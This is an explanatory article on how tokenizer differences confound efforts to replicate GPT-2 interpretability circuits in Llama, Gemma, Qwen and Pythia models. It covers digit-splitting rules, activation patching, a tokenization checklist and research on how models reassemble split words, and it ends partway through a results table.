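# Tokenizer differences as a confound when replicating language model circuits across model families

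## Why a tokenizer can be mistaken for a difference in mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, part by part, how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Some of its best-known results on language models come from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers took simple tasks, such as ending a sentence with the right person's name, and identified the small set of internal parts that performs each one. The obvious next step is to repeat the analysis on another model family, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or EleutherAI's Pythia. Models in a family come from one developer and share a design and usually a tokenizer. These families split text into pieces differently from GPT-2, and this difference alone can make a replication fail or turn up other components. Readers of such a result have to decide whether the two models compute the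 answer differently or only received the text in different pieces.

### Tokens and how a tokenizer gets them

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. Each token is an item in the model's fixed vocabulary, such as a word, a piece of a word, a number or a character. The model uses the token's ID number to look up a vector (a list of numbers). It then works with one vector per token and has no direct access to the spelling.

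Most current vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, a compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted to text. The procedure starts with every word as a string of single characters plus an end-of-word mark. It counts all adjacent pairs, fuses the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until it has made as many merges as the designer asked for. Their toy example has four words, *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. With a dot for the end of a word, the first four merges are:

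1. r + · becomes r· (from *newer* and *wider*)
2. l + o becomes lo (from *low* and *lowest*)
3. lo + w becomes low (from the same two words)
4. e + r· becomes er· (from *newer* and *wider*)

The word *lower* was not among the four, but the same merges, applied in order, turn it into two tokens, low and er·. If *lower* had appeared often enough in the word list, later merges would have joined them into one. So whether a word is a single token depends on which text the tokenizer's makers counted and when they stopped merging, not on the model that later uses the vocabulary.

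Real tokenizers also have rules about such things as digits and spaces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs", which one tokenizer keeps whole and another splits into "dog" and "s". A model with the second tokenizer can reuse what it has learned about "dog", but it then has to combine that with the plural. Many interpretability researchers use the software library TransformerLens, whose tutorial *Exploratory Analysis Demo* warns that removing a space or changing a capital letter changes the tokens. In the tutorial's example, GPT-2's token for "Mary" in mid-sentence includes the space before the name.

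Tokenizers mostly treat ordinary words the same way. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, cite an estimate that over 90% of common words are single tokens, which would explain why swapping tokenizers often changes overall performance so little. But the classic circuit tasks depend on people's names and on years, and splitting just one of these into several tokens is enough to spoil the prompt.

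### What a circuit claim amounts to

GPT-2 and its successors are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. The model updates this vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Both add their output to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

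A circuit's computations happen at token positions, so a name has one residual stream for each of its tokens. If a tokenizer splits a name into three tokens, only attention heads can combine information from the three streams.

A circuit is the small set of components and connections that carries out a given task. Two circuits recur throughout the literature. In the indirect object task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behavior to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, using only names that its tokenizer encodes as single tokens. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used only years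 that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into two pairs of digits.

The main evidence for a circuit comes from activation patching, which replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another run to see what the component contributes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's output replaced by the saved version. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. Components that carry only the information that the text is English, or that a place name should follow, have the same output in both runs, so patching them doesn't change the answer.

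The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Suppose a model answers correctly on a clean prompt but not on a corrupted one. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different questions. If the output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not recover the answer, but breaking A alone ruins it. In either direction, the result applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

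A patching experiment also needs a measure of how far the answer moved. The usual one is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer token minus its score for a chosen wrong one:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

Anything that raises the logits of both names equally, such as a component that promotes names in general, cancels out. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that only damages the model can lower the score of the wrong answer and so look like an improvement. The measure also requires each answer to be one token, which was true in GPT-2 because the researchers had chosen single-token names.

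### Everything changes at once

Moving from GPT-2 small to a Llama or Gemma model changes the tokenizer, along with the training data, size, position encoding and parts of the architecture. The tokenizer and these other differences are all confounds, meaning that they change along with the factor under study and could themselves explain the result. Altıntaş and colleagues consider it "fraught" to compare the tokenizers of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Llama 3 by comparing the models, because the models also differ in other ways. They instead trained fourteen models that are alike in architecture, data sources and training budget but differ in their tokenizers.

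Circuit researchers have mostly not had matched models to compare. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. On the indirect object task, removing a single head did at least 80% of the possible damage in every Qwen2.5 model, whereas Pythia needed two to five removals. Venkatesh credits grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share keys and values. That may be right, but Venkatesh acknowledges in the limitations section that training data, tokenizer and training recipe also differ, and that only matched models could isolate the cause, so the title is stronger than the design allows. Venkatesh kept only sentences whose names are single tokens, which rules out split names as the explanation on this task. On a companion task about recalling facts, however, even the text differed, because the Pythia prompts were plain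 completions and the Qwen2.5 prompts were questions and answers.

Comparing more models helps, up to a point. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) covers nineteen models with seven groups of tokenizers. That was enough to show that model family predicts agreement between models better than tokenizer does, but by the paper's own account, it was not enough to rule out a contribution from the tokenizer.

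### Three ways the tokenizer interferes

Sometimes a task cannot be posed with a different tokenizer. Greater-than works in GPT-2 because the prompt stops at "17" and the natural next token is a pair of digits. A tokenizer that cuts digits into groups of three from the left, as Altıntaş and colleagues describe for GPT-4, splits 1732 into 173 and 2. In ordinary text it never produces 17 as the first piece of a four-digit year, so a prompt that ends there has no natural two-digit continuation. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) ran greater-than only on GPT-2 small because the tokenizer of Llama 3 8B was incompatible with the set-up. Someone who ran the old prompts anyway could easily conclude that Llama 3 cannot compare years. Tokenization had already restricted the task in GPT-2, whose tokenizer keeps 1700 whole, so Hanna and colleagues had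 to exclude it along with every other single-token year.

In other cases the experiment runs and returns a number, but the number no longer measures the same thing. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Marina" into "Mar" and "ina", and "Marcus" into "Mar" and "cus". The logit difference between the two names at the next token is then logit("Mar") − logit("Mar"), which is zero whatever the model has computed. Token positions can also shift. Haklay and colleagues note that the GPT-2 circuit for the indirect object task relies on five roles, each a single token. One of these is the token right after the first mention of the subject. If the subject's name is two tokens long, the token after its first piece is the rest of the name, so a researcher who patches "the same position" patches part of the name instead of the token that follows it.

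This kind of interference worries me-too replications most, since an unposable task at least fails loudly.

Third, even if the prompt and the measurement are both sound, the model may have to do extra work to assemble a split word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that Llama 2 7B normally receives whole and split them in two. They then compared the model's late-layer vector at the last piece with its vector for the intact word, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91. "Error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48, so for most purposes the model had failed to reassemble the word. Early attention heads and MLPs do this assembly. They would show up as important in a patching experiment on split names, and a researcher comparing the results with GPT-2 would list them as new parts of the circuit, though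 they may have nothing to do with choosing between Mary and John.

### What would count as a replication

Whether a tokenizer has confounded a replication depends on what the replication was supposed to find. The strictest standard requires the same heads to do the same thing, so that layer 9, head 6 does in the new model what it did in the old one. Replications across families cannot be expected to meet this standard, even when the tokenizers are identical. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary even between two models with the same design and training data. A head's function can also change within a single model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that one head in a small Pythia model began copying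 the correct name early in training and abruptly stopped later, while other heads took over.

The list of components in a circuit can change even when the model stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a simple copying task, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits looked different, yet the connections specific to one frequency band also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. A different list of components is therefore weak evidence of a different mechanism. A change of tokenizer could produce similar differences, because a name that is a common token in one vocabulary can be a rare one in another.

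A looser standard is the same kinds of heads. Trott treats shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, wherever in the model the heads sit. This standard can fail too, and it can fail without any split words. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, built indirect object prompts in which every token is a single token in all three models' tokenizers, then removed one kind of head at a time:

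| Model | Kind of head that mattered most | Fall in accuracy when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | heads that attend to the preceding token | 82 points |
| OLMo 1B | heads that suppress the repeated name | 32 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | heads that copy the correct name | 18 points |

Taken at face value, this means that matching the tokens does not make the circuits match, and that a replicator should not blame the tokenizer without checking. But Xu also reports that GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. Something in the prompts or the scoring must differ between the two studies, and until someone finds out what, the table is only suggestive.

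The loosest standard, and probably the one most people care about, is that the models use the same algorithm. For the indirect object task, that means finding the names, discarding the repeated one and producing the one that remains. Tigges and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the effect at each step passed through the kind of head that the algorithm predicts. The shares were generally above 50% across training and across Pythia models of different sizes, even as individual heads joined and left the circuit. This was true even though the smallest model they tested this way did not use one kind of head that the larger ones used. But all Pythia models share a tokenizer, so the result doesn't show what happens when the tokens change.

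*What, Where, and How* (2026), a comparison of two code models, suggests that asking whether a circuit is universal combines several questions. The same concepts had dedicated circuitry in both models, but the models processed them at different depths, and the circuits built up differently over the layers. By that reasoning, a Llama circuit could still replicate GPT-2's algorithm even if it starts a few layers later, after some early heads have rejoined a name split by the tokenizer. To claim that, a researcher has to show that the later steps do the same job once the name is rejoined. Makou and colleagues could check whether two circuits were interchangeable by running each on the other's prompts, since both came from one model. Researchers can't transplant heads that way across model families, so they have to rely on tests of function, with prompts and scores that mean the same thing in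 both models.

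## How each tokenizer splits names and numbers

A tokenizer usually works in two stages. A fixed rule first cuts the text into chunks, such as a word together with the space before it. Byte-pair encoding then builds tokens through merges within each chunk, never across chunks. How a name splits depends mostly on the merges, while how a number splits depends mostly on the rule, which differs between developers. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) surveyed 19 open models from eight families. A common rule cuts digits into short runs, often of one to three. Qwen and some DeepSeek models instead make each digit a separate chunk.

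### GPT-2 and Pythia

GPT-2 has no special rule for long numbers. *Neural Models for Source Code Synthesis and Completion* (2024) explains that its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens consists of 256 single bytes, 50,000 merges and an end-of-text token. Common numbers became single tokens, and the rest are split into whatever pieces the merges produce. In an example from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), 127 is one token but 677 and 804 take two each. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) mapped all the three-digit strings in GPT-3's tokenizer. They found that nearly every multiple of ten had its own token, but saw no clear structure otherwise. Their findings should apply to GPT-2 too, since the two tokenizers differ only in 24 tokens for runs of spaces, according to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024).

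Recent years are common numbers, and Buckley (2024) reports that GPT-2 has a separate token for each year from 1930 to 2020. For example, "1987" is one token, while "1732" is split into "17" and "32". Most twentieth-century dates are therefore unusable in the greater-than prompts, even in GPT-2.

Pythia's tokenizer has the same number of tokens as GPT-2's, so the two are easy to confuse, but *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) traces Pythia's to GPT-NeoX, an earlier EleutherAI project. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) says the developers learned new merges from the Pile, their own collection of training text. It lists three changes from GPT-2's tokenizer, none of which concerns digits. Singh and Strouse also class OLMo, which used the same tokenizer, as plain byte-pair encoding. Pythia's number splits are therefore irregular too, but they may fall in different places from GPT-2's. They can't be predicted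 from a rule, so a replicator has to look up how the tokenizer splits each year.

### Two simplifications about newer models

Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemma split every number into digits, but Llama 3 doesn't. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) gives token counts for 9, 10, 99 and 100. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 use one token per digit. Mistral 7B v0.3 and Phi-3.5 do the same but add a token for the space in front. Llama 3 uses a single token for each of the four numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss have a token for every number of up to three digits.

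Cacioli found that in all six models tested, the internal representations of 9 and 10 lie further apart than a smooth scale of number size would predict. Llama 3 shows this gap even though it has one token for 9 and one for 10, so a change in token count can't be the whole cause.

Models newer than GPT-2 don't always have larger vocabularies. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) gives 32,000 tokens for Llama 2, fewer than GPT-2 has, and 128,256 for Llama 3. *QTOK* (Chelombitko, Safronov and Komissarov, 2024) gives about 256,000 for Gemma. Someone who moves from GPT-2 to Llama 2 may therefore find more split names.

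Vocabulary size is only a rough guide to how a tokenizer splits names. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 28,000 of Llama 3's tokens were added for languages other than English and don't affect how English text is split. The other 100,000 come from OpenAI's tokenizer, and the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) says that Qwen's vocabulary also started from an OpenAI one. Llama 3 and Qwen therefore probably split many English names the same way, although they treat numbers differently. Replicating a result in both families tests it across less tokenizer variety than the use of two families suggests.

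| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | How it splits numbers | "1732" | "1987" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | irregular merges | 17, 32 | 1987 |
| Pythia | 50,257 | irregular merges of its own | look up | look up |
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | every digit | 1, 7, 3, 2 | 1, 9, 8, 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 (v0.3: 32,768) | every digit | 1, 7, 3, 2 | 1, 9, 8, 7 |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | up to three, from the left | 173, 2 | 198, 7 |
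| Gemma 2 | about 256,000 | every digit | 1, 7, 3, 2 | 1, 9, 8, 7 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen 3 | about 152,000 | every digit | 1, 7, 3, 2 | 1, 9, 8, 7 |
| gpt-oss | 200,019 | up to three, from the left | 173, 2 | 198, 7 |
| Trinity Large | 200,000 | up to three, from the right | 1, 732 | 1, 987 |

The splits omit any token for a space before the number. "1732" takes two tokens in GPT-2, Llama 3 and Trinity Large, a 2026 model from the company Arcee AI, but each tokenizer puts the boundary in a different place. A script that only counts tokens would pass all three. Only GPT-2's boundary suits the greater-than task, so the original prompts fail on Llama 3.

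### The newest models, and what a vocabulary size means

Models in the same family can have different tokenizers. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 and Llama 4 share less than half of their vocabulary, whereas Qwen2.5 and its coding variant have the same tokenizer. Chelombitko and colleagues found only 13 distinct tokenizers among 58 models, partly because many of the models were fine-tuned versions of others. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) measures 248,044 tokens in Qwen 3.6, compared with about 152,000 in earlier Qwen models, so the rule for splitting digits may have changed too. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 262,144 tokens for Gemma 3, 200,000 for Llama 4 and 131,072 for Mistral 3, all different from the previous generation. Li and colleagues say that Llama 4, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V3 have converged on a similar scheme for numbers.

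Small disagreements between published vocabulary sizes are usually harmless. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* gives 199,998 for gpt-oss, while *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives 200,019. Some counts include special tokens, such as the end-of-text marker, and others leave them out. Developers may also pad the vocabulary with unused entries, as in the 248,320 listed in Qwen 3.6's configuration file.

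Even a documented digit rule needs checking against the tokenizer's output. The rule only limits how many digits a token may cover, and the vocabulary may not contain tokens of that length. *TokEval* (2026) describes a tokenizer built with a method other than byte-pair encoding that had a rule for groups of three digits, but its finished vocabulary had no number token longer than one digit.

### Grouping digits from the left or from the right

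Singh and Strouse showed in 2024 that the direction of digit grouping could determine whether a model added correctly. One of their examples is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Grouping from the left splits the addends into 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, and the answer into 118, 315, 36. The answer has one more digit than the addends, so its tokens cover different decimal places from theirs. Grouping from the right splits the addends into 8, 302, 080 and 3, 529, 456, and the answer into 11, 831, 536, so the decimal places line up.

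OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so Singh and Strouse forced right-to-left grouping by writing commas in the numbers. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Dollar signs and hash marks in the same places worked about as well, and separators that kept the left-to-right grouping did not help. This suggests that the gain came from the grouping, rather than from the familiarity of commas in large numbers or the extra computation that additional tokens allow. With left-to-right grouping, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time when the answer was longer than both addends. Nearly all its errors in these cases had the correct first three digits, which make up the first token of the answer, and a wrong fourth digit.

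Buckley repeated the experiment with more models later that year. Commas raised scores by 46.7 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 30 for Llama 3 70B, but only 4.3 for GPT-4o, which already scored 94% without them. Buckley also inferred that Anthropic's Claude 3 grouped digits from the right. He asked it to copy "1000", cut off its output after a set number of tokens, and got "1" as the first piece of the number. Grouping from the left would have given "100". Buckley expected all future models to group digits from the right.

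Tokenizers still differ in the direction they group digits. Trinity Large groups from the right, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) cites Singh and Strouse as the reason. gpt-oss still groups from the left, and Qwen 3 makes each digit a separate token, so direction doesn't matter. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reconstructs a Claude tokenizer with the same digit groups as GPT-4o's, which start from the left. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from token counts for two Claude models in September 2026, but counts can't show the direction, because a number with k digits fills k/3 groups, rounded up, from either end. The paper also acknowledges that the boundaries could move as a number grows. For open models, replicators can check the grouping by printing the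 tokens.

### Differences that the text does not show

**Spaces before words.** GPT-2's usual token for "Mary" includes the space before it, so the name gets a different token when it is the first word of a prompt. Llama 2's tokenizer treats the start of a text as the start of a word, as *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) notes, so "Mary" gets the same token in both positions. The technical report on *Yi* (2024), a family of models from 01.AI, explains that many English-first tokenizers do this by adding an invisible space at the start of the text. Yi's developers left it out, partly because it doesn't help when a sentence opens with a quotation mark. *GPT-NeoX-20B* describes consistent treatment of the first word as one of its changes from GPT-2.

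If an indirect object prompt opens with a name that appears again later, the two mentions are the same token in Llama 2 but different tokens in GPT-2. An attention head that detects exact repeats would then match the two mentions more easily in Llama 2, and this effect of the tokenizer would look like a difference between the circuits.

The invisible space also makes it harder to find the answer's token ID. In GPT-2, tokenizing "Mary" alone gives the token without a leading space, but the one that follows "gave a drink to" includes the space. Adding a space before the name fixes this for GPT-2, but in Llama 2 it adds a second space to the one the tokenizer supplies.

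GPT-2 can put the space before a number and the number's first digits into one token. Qwen2.5 merges a space into a following word but, according to *Watermark Claims Under Test*, keeps the space before a number as a separate token. In "year 1732", the space and the number therefore take two tokens in GPT-2 and five in Qwen2.5.

If a prompt ends with a space, even a stray one left in the template, a tokenizer that normally attaches spaces to the next word makes that space a separate token. The natural continuation is then "Mary" without a leading space, so the logit of the usual token, which includes the space, no longer measures the right answer.

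Li and colleagues measured how much such details can affect accuracy on programming tasks. When they put a space after every operator in Java code, which doesn't change what the program does, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 43.15% to 34.88%. Token boundaries may not account for the whole drop, because code with these spaces is also much rarer on GitHub, and so presumably in the training data.

**Capital letters.** *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson et al., 2024) reports that Llama 2 splits "Hawaii" into two tokens ("Hawai" and "i") but "hawaii" into four ("ha", "w", "ai" and "i"). Converting prompts to lower case can therefore double the number of tokens in a name.

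**Start tokens.** Many models expect a special token at the start of the text. According to the documentation site Mintlify, the tokenizer in Meta's Llama 2 code adds this token only if the caller asks for it. With the start token, "Hello world" is three tokens instead of two, and every word sits one position later. If a patching script takes its positions from a run without the start token and applies them to a run with it, the script will change the preceding token instead of the intended one.

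**Chat formatting.** Chat models are tuned on conversations with markers around each message. These markers are often single special tokens, but according to PyTorch's *Llama2Tokenizer* documentation, Llama 2's tags for instructions and system messages are not. The tokenizer splits them like ordinary text, so the number of formatting tokens around the same question can differ between chat models. Using plain text with base models, which haven't been tuned for chat, avoids this problem.

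### The check to run before any replication

The check needs the tokenizers but not the models, so it can run on a laptop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows the Hugging Face transformers calls that load a tokenizer, convert text to IDs, show the token for each ID and convert the IDs back to text. Below, "slot" means a place in the template where a name or number goes.

1. **Tokenize every filled template in every model.** Use every name and number in the experiment, and include the start token and any chat formatting. A list of names tokenized on its own misses the effect of the surrounding spaces.
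2. **Print the tokens as text and convert them back into the prompt.** Chelombitko and colleagues found that tokenizers mark a leading space with different symbols. Replace these with one symbol before comparing models, or identical tokens will look different.
3. **Count the tokens in each slot and record where they break.** Within a model, every filling of a slot should have the same number of tokens. Across models, compare the pieces too, since 17, 32 and 173, 2 have the same count.
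4. **Compare positions.** In each model, the clean and corrupted versions of a prompt should have the same length, with every slot in the same place. Across models, record the position of each role separately instead of reusing GPT-2's numbers.
5. **Tokenize the prompt and answer together.** Do this for the right answer and for the wrong one. The prompt's own tokens should stay the same when the answer follows, and the two answers should differ in their first new token. Numbers can fail this test just as "Marina" and "Marcus" did: according to *LLM-as-Jev*, Qwen and Llama 2 start both 1 and 10 with the token 1.
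6. **Save the results with the tokenizer's version and settings.** Someone who later gets a different circuit can then see whether the prompts had the same tokens.

If only some names split into several tokens, the usual remedy is the single-token filter, which keeps only the names, words or numbers that are one token in every model compared. The list gets shorter as more models are added, and for four-digit years it is empty if the comparison includes any of Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen2.5.

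## What models do with a word split into several tokens

When the single-token filter leaves too few names, a replication has to use names that at least one model's tokenizer splits into several tokens. That model's early layers then have to combine the tokens of each split name into one representation of the whole name, a process researchers call detokenization.

Attention heads bring in information only from earlier positions, so the last token of a word is the first position where information from all of its tokens is available. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the residual stream at that position.

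### How Llama 2 puts a word together

Busigin and Pinter used their artificial splits of Llama 2 7B's single-token words to find the components responsible. A text's canonical tokenization is the split its tokenizer produces. Llama 2's canonical tokenization of "table" is a single token, not "ta" + "ble".

Their measure of success, canonicity, is the similarity score described earlier, taken at the second-to-last layer:

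canonicity = cosine similarity (residual stream at the last piece of the split word, residual stream at the single token)

Busigin and Pinter avoided the last layer because it reshapes the vector to predict the next token. Canonicity tracks the model's behavior. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

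Whether a model interprets a word correctly can depend on how the word is split. After "ad" + "vanced", Llama 2 predicts much the same continuations as after "advanced", such as "technology". After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently taking the "d" for the start of "draft" or "diet".

To separate the effects of attention and the MLPs, Busigin and Pinter paired splits that succeeded with splits that failed. In 6,409 pairs, the words share their last token but not their first, as with "po" + "or" (a success) and "err" + "or" (a failure). Any difference at the last position must then have come from the first token through attention. In another 6,254 pairs, the words share their first token but not their last, as with "fo" + "lder" (canonicity 0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). Attention can then bring almost the same information from the first token in both runs, so the difference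 must arise at the last position itself.

They copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed run and let the model finish. For the first example, the question is how far the final vector for "err" + "or" moves towards the one for "poor". Without a patch, the failed runs had an average similarity of about 0.43 to the other word, compared with 0.95 for the successful runs. The score is the share of this gap that the patch closes:

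gap closed = (similarity after the patch − 0.43) / (0.95 − 0.43)

When the first token differed, patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since Busigin and Pinter count from 0) closed 53% of the gap, the largest effect of any single component. When the last token differed, the same patch closed only 1%, while patching the layer 1 MLP closed 53%. So attention carries information about the earlier token to the last token's position, and the MLP combines it with the information already there.

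Patching attention heads 24, 27 and 28 in layer 1 together closed 39% of the gap. Each head adds a weak signal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053 to the whole word's embedding.

Early attention heads read the preceding token in all kinds of text, so their role here might not be specific to split words. To test this, Busigin and Pinter made the same patch between ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same scale. The patches also changed what the model predicts. In the pairs with different first tokens, the attention patch raised agreement with the top prediction after the intact source word from 3.5% to 27.6%, while a patch from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%.

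Layer 1 is the largest step in the process but not the only one, since neither patch closes much more than half of the gap. Setting the layer 1 MLP's output to zero lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and doing the same in layer 0 has a similar effect. Beyond layer 3, removing an MLP's output has almost no effect.

### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to process. Busigin and Pinter patched the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2, that was layer 2 for words in two pieces, layer 5 for three pieces and layer 6 for six. Going from two pieces to three therefore added three layers, while going from three to six added only one.

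In longer words, the middle pieces relay information about the first piece to the last, each about one layer later than the piece before it. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle positions at once, canonicity at the last position fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The same measurement of depth in other models gives very different numbers:

| Model | Layers in the model | Tokenizer | Position encoding | Layer reached, 2 pieces | 3 pieces | 4 pieces |
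|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | GPT-2's | rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | its own | rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | its own | rotary | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | GPT-NeoX's | rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | 30 | its own | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24 | GPT-2's | learned | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | GPT-2's | learned | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | GPT-2's | learned | 7 | 14 | 17 |
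| OPT 6.7B | 32 | GPT-2's | learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Position encoding gives a model information about token order. GPT-2 learns a vector for each absolute position, counted from the start of the text, and adds it to the token's vector. Rotary encoding makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to that distance.

Across all twelve models they tested, Busigin and Pinter put the range for two-piece words at 1 to 5 layers with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 with learned absolute positions. They suggest that a head using distances can find the preceding token in one step, while a model using absolute positions needs several layers to locate it. They haven't tested this explanation.

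If GPT-2 takes longer than Llama to assemble split names, part of that difference is tied to position encoding rather than the tokenizer. The most useful comparison is between two EleutherAI models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which both use GPT-2's tokenizer and were trained on the Pile. For two-piece words, GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reaches the 80% mark at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reaches it at layer 5.

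The evidence is weaker than twelve models would suggest, though, because only GPT-J separates the effect of position encoding from that of the tokenizer. All five models with learned positions use GPT-2's tokenizer, and GPT-J is the only rotary model that does. GPT-J is also more than four times the size of GPT-Neo, but size probably doesn't explain their difference. Pythia 410M has the same three values as Pythia 6.9B, and OPT 6.7B needs more layers than OPT 1.3B.

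Busigin and Pinter didn't test GPT-2 small, the model in which the classic circuits were found. It has only 12 layers, fewer than GPT-2 Large takes to reach the 80% mark on a word split into three tokens, so it must assemble such words either in fewer layers or less completely.

### What GPT-2 small's weights show

Some evidence about GPT-2 small comes from its weights. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, analyzed its first attention layer without choosing any prompts. At the input to that layer, the vector at each position is the token's vector *e* plus the position's vector *p*. A head's attention score from the current position *i* to an earlier position *j* therefore breaks up into separate terms. Leaving out the scaling that the model applies to its inputs:

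score = e_i W e_j + p_i W p_j + b e_j + b p_j + two mixed terms

Here W is a matrix and b a vector, both computed from the head's weights. The first term measures which tokens the head links, regardless of their positions in the text. Kamoda and colleagues computed this term for every possible earlier token in the vocabulary. In head 7, the two earlier tokens with the highest scores for "iens" are "sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top five include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

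AUROC measures how well each head's scores pick out pairs of tokens that often occur together in real text, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Head 7 scored 0.88, the highest of the 12 heads. The two terms that depend only on position favor nearby tokens, so head 7 tends to attend to nearby tokens that are likely to belong with the current one.

Head 1's scores, by contrast, are highest when the earlier token is identical to the current one. The indirect object task needs this matching because the model has to detect which name the prompt repeats. But the head matches tokens, so if a tokenizer gives "Marina" and "Marcus" the same first piece, a head like this would detect a partial repeat even though the names are different.

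These findings seem to conflict with those of Busigin and Pinter, who found that patching the residual stream after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap in GPT-2 Large and XL, compared with 82.8% in GPT-J. But both results can hold, because a head can attend to the right piece without carrying over enough information to identify the word. Kamoda and colleagues also call their account partial. A head should ignore the preceding token when the current one is already a complete word, and they leave open how this happens. Their analysis doesn't transfer directly to Llama 3 or Gemma 2, because those models have no learned position vectors and no bias terms in these layers.

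### Rotary models also differ among themselves

Position encoding can't account for every difference in where assembly happens. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed models text one character at a time, without explicit word boundaries. At each layer, they counted how many of the canonical tokens they could decode from the residual stream. They also measured how much accuracy the models lost on multiple-choice questions. On the science questions of ARC-Easy, the results were:

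| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single characters | Canonical tokens recovered at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

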